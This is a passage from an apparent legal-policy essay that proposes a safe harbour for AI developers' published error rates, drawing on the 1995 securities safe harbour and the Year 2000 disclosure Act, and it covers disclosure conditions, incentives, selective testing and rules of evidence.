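These warnings contained information, whereas fear of lawsuits may have made drug labels longer without making them more useful. At high-risk companies, a warning longer than the researchers' model predicted tended to come before a year of larger swings in the share price. High-risk companies' warnings were also significantly more informative than those of low-risk companies while disclosure was voluntary, but the difference disappeared after the SEC's order.

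Even the better warnings repeated most of the previous year's text, although courts had threatened to withhold protection from boilerplate. The median overlap with the previous year was about 61% at high-risk companies and 77% at low-risk ones. Warnings from two different companies typically overlapped by 1% or 2%.

The results suggest that a safe harbour mainly influences companies that expect to be sued. OpenAI, which already faces many lawsuits, might use one for its error rates. A small company that sells a dosing chatbot to a few hospitals may not, because it thinks a lawsuit is unlikely. The low-risk companies apparently held back for the same reason until the SEC forced them to act.

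### The Year 2000 Act

Three years later, Congress also protected test results. Many computers stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. Companies needed to know whether their suppliers' systems would keep working, but the suppliers were reluctant to tell them. The suppliers feared lawsuits if their statements proved inaccurate, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999).

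The *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) protected these statements in three main ways:

- Someone suing over a false statement had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the company knew it was false or misleading, intended to deceive, or was reckless about its accuracy. An honest but careless company was safe.
- If a company labelled a written statement as a "year 2000 readiness disclosure", opponents in a private lawsuit generally could not use it to prove that what it said was true.
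- A statement did not change an existing contract or warranty, though one made while the parties were agreeing a contract could still count.

*Congress passes Year 2000 Legislation* (Burke, 1999) explains the legislation's purpose with a story about a seller of Christmas cookies who discovers drain cleaner in a batch already sold and telephones every buyer. The call protects the buyers and limits what the seller owes, so the law should not allow it as evidence against the seller.

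Congress also limited the protection. Regulators could still act against false statements, and consumers could still sue over false statements in advertisements aimed at them. The Act also allowed claims that were not based exclusively on a statement. Clinton (1998), in *Statement on Signing the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, stressed that the Act would not affect liability for computer failures. A hospital whose equipment stopped on 1 January 2000 could still sue over the equipment, whatever the manufacturer had published.

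It is hard to tell how much the Act achieved. Four months after it passed, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem still found disclosure poor in most industries. It compared companies' self-reports to "letting students grade their own tests". Companies still most often cited fear of lawsuits and loss of competitive advantage as their reasons for saying little.

Other reports on companies' Year 2000 disclosures were more positive. IR Impact's *Countdown continues* (1999) noted that the SEC and private organisations were reporting better disclosure by the beginning of that year. But the SEC had publicly rebuked companies for poor disclosures in 1998, which could explain the improvement just as well. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found that nearly every business with a website had linked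 to a statement about its readiness. The committee did not measure how many of those statements were informative, or how many companies would have published them anyway as the deadline approached.

### A safe harbour for error rates

Neither Act protects an AI developer's error rate today, but a new safe harbour could borrow from both. It would protect the developer in private lawsuits over an inaccurate rate if the developer published the rate together with:

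- the task, and the kinds of people or material that the test covered
- a description of the test, including the number of questions, how the developer chose them, who marked the answers and what counted as wrong
- the date and the version of the model
- a margin of error
- separate results for any group on which the system did much worse

The developer would have to mark the figure as out of date within, say, 30 days of replacing the model, and correct it promptly after learning of a mistake. It would lose all protection if it knew the statement was false or misleading, or was reckless about whether it was. The text should say this explicitly, because courts have disagreed about whether good warnings under the 1995 Act protect even a forecast that the speaker knew was false. *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (Horwich, 2010) is devoted to that question.

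| Statement | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dose chatbot: "98% accurate" | No | It hides the children's results |
| Dose chatbot: "Wrong on 8% of 1,000 dose questions, mostly for children" | No | It lacks a date, a version, a margin of error and separate rates |
| Dose chatbot: "In March, version 4 was wrong on 2% of 800 adult questions (likely range 1.2–3.2%) and 32% of 200 children's questions (26–39%)", with the test described | Yes | It meets every condition |
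| Text detector: "98% accurate", tested only on research abstracts | No | It does not name the kind of text |
| Text detector: "98% on research abstracts", with the test described | Only if the developer has no much worse result for other text | Otherwise it must publish that result too |

Workado would have failed on the last line too, because its model did much worse on other text.

Suppose a hospital buys the dose chatbot relying on the protected statement, then measures an error rate of 4% for adults, outside the published range. The hospital could not sue over the statement if the developer had merely been unlucky in its testing or marked a few answers wrongly. It could still sue if it had negotiated a guaranteed error rate in its contract.

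The protection should cover the figure but not the description of the test. If the developer wrote that pharmacists marked all the answers when a language model marked most of them, it should lose protection even if the mistake was innocent. Buyers can allow for a small or unusual test only if they know about it, and a developer can describe its test correctly far more easily than it can predict future errors. The 1998 Act protected careless descriptions as well as careless figures.

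The updating rule would not require the developer to repeat the test for every new model. The developer could mark the old result "version 4, since replaced" at almost no cost, but if it knew that version 5 was worse, it would have to say so. The 1995 Act requires no updates to forecasts, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, but developers replace models too often for the same exemption to work here.

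### Using good results to bring out bad ones

The condition about separate results matters because legal protection alone gives a developer little reason to publish unfavourable results. In the earlier model, the developer gained $4 million in sales by publishing a favourable result and lost $2 million by publishing the children's error rate. Losing a lawsuit cost $60 million, and the chance of losing one was 2% if the developer stayed vague and 10% if it published.

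If the safe harbour cut that 10% to 4%, the developer would still face the 2% risk from wrong answers, plus another 2% because injured people could use its figures as evidence. The table is based on the assumption that the gain and the loss in sales can be added together.

| Choice | Change in sales | Extra expected damages | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay vague | None | None | $0 |
| Publish only the adult rate, without protection | +$4 million | $4.8 million | −$0.8 million |
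| Publish both rates, with protection | +$2 million | $1.2 million | +$0.8 million |

The developer does best to publish both error rates, because the safe harbour protects the 2% figure only if the developer also discloses the 32% rate for children. If publishing the children's rate cost it more than $2.8 million in sales, it would go back to vague descriptions. A developer with only bad results would never use the safe harbour, so only a duty to publish, such as the AI Act's, could make it disclose them.

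Protection could also make published error rates less persuasive, since they are credible partly because publishing them carries legal risk. If hospitals trusted a protected figure less, and the gain from the adult rate fell from $4 million to $3 million, publishing both rates would no longer be profitable. Keeping developers liable for recklessness would preserve some of that trust, as would leaving regulators free to act, so that the FTC could still demand evidence for the figure, as it did from Workado.

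### Selective testing and flattering tests

A developer could meet every condition and still mislead buyers by testing repeatedly and publishing only the best result. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 5% of questions and the developer runs ten tests of 200 questions each. By chance alone, the best result will typically show an error rate of about 3%, and the developer could publish it with a completely true description of that test.

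Drug regulators faced a similar problem with clinical trials, and now require companies to register many trials publicly in advance. A safe harbour could likewise protect only results from tests registered beforehand, and require the developer to publish all registered results for the same task and model version. The developer could still run private trials first and register only when it expected to do well, but a good result on fresh questions would be informative anyway.

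Requiring developers to publish private tests too would close the gap but discourage testing, the problem that Polinsky and Shavell identified. A compromise is to require developers to publish an unregistered result only if it shows a serious danger in a use they advertise. The developer that found 64 wrong children's doses in a private test could not then hide them by registering a new test on adults alone.

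Developers can also get a lower error rate by choosing easy test questions, training the model on them, using settings that customers don't get, or defining an error so narrowly that few answers qualify. Pieces' "severe hallucination rate" showed how much can depend on one definition. A careful reader could tell from the description that a definition was narrow, but not that the model had already seen the questions. The safe harbour should therefore require the developer to keep the test questions out of training and to test the version and settings it sells. In a later lawsuit, a court could check both against the developer's records.

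### Who sets the test

If each developer designs its own test, buyers cannot easily compare the results, because one developer might test common drugs and another rare ones. A standard test would make the results comparable, but developers would soon train for it, and if the test were poor, the law would protect unreliable figures.

The AI Act mostly leaves open how developers should measure accuracy. Article 15 requires the European Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, points developers to prEN 18229-2, a draft European standard on accuracy and robustness that was still awaiting approval when AESIA wrote. Until such benchmarks and standards are ready, a developer could declare an accuracy level from a test of its own choosing and argue that it had complied.

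In preparing for the Year 2000 computer problem, telecommunications companies assessed the power industry's readiness, banks assessed telecommunications, and the power industry assessed both, according to the Senate committee's final report. Each had a strong reason to be accurate because it depended on the others. Hospitals are in a similar position, so a group of them could write the dose questions, keep them secret, replace them regularly and charge developers for each test.

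A safe harbour could favour independent tests without excluding developers' own. A developer that tested its own system might have to prove that it had taken reasonable care, as under SB 53's exception. If an independent body ran the test, the claimant might have to prove that the developer knew the figure was false or was reckless about whether it was true, as under the 1998 Act. Small developers that could not afford an outside test could then still publish their own figures, while those that paid for one would get more protection. The developer of a general chatbot would gain protection one task at a time, as it published a figure for each.

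### Limits on test results as evidence

Protection against suits over the statement would not stop an injured person from quoting a correct error rate in court.

The 1998 Act's evidence rule addressed that problem narrowly, and a similar rule would give only modest protection to a developer worried about discovery. The parents of the injured child could not use the published 32% figure to prove that the chatbot was often wrong about children's doses, but they could still ask for the spreadsheet behind it. They could perhaps also use the figure to show that the developer knew of the danger, since the 1998 rule excluded a disclosure only as proof that it was true.

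Congress offered more secrecy for information about the Year 2000 problem that federal agencies formally requested. The agency could not share the answers with third parties without consent, and nobody could use them in a civil lawsuit, though people could use the same information if they obtained it separately. A similar rule for AI might help a regulator learn which chatbots get children's doses wrong, but a nurse would still see only the general warning that a chatbot "can make mistakes".

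A broader rule could keep the internal test itself out of court. A 2005 federal law does something like this for hospitals that report errors to patient safety organisations, although patients can still use ordinary medical records. Such a rule would make developers less afraid to test. But it would also protect a developer that found the 32% error rate, told nobody and kept selling the chatbot, and the parents would lose their best evidence against that developer.

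American courts already have a more limited rule for safety improvements. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars claimants from using a precaution that a company took after an injury to prove that the company was negligent or that its product needed a warning. If the developer added "Often wrong on children's doses" after the first injury, the parents generally could not use the new warning to show that the old one was inadequate. They could still use an earlier test that revealed the danger.

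Lawmakers could make any wider privilege depend on publication. A developer could keep its working papers out of court only if it promptly published the chatbot's error rate for children and warned nurses about it. If those papers were kept out, the parents would need another way to prove how often the chatbot was wrong. They could hire a pharmacist to test it, but by the time they sued, the developer might have replaced the version that gave the answer that led to the death or injury. The privilege should therefore also require the developer to keep old versions and let claimants test them.
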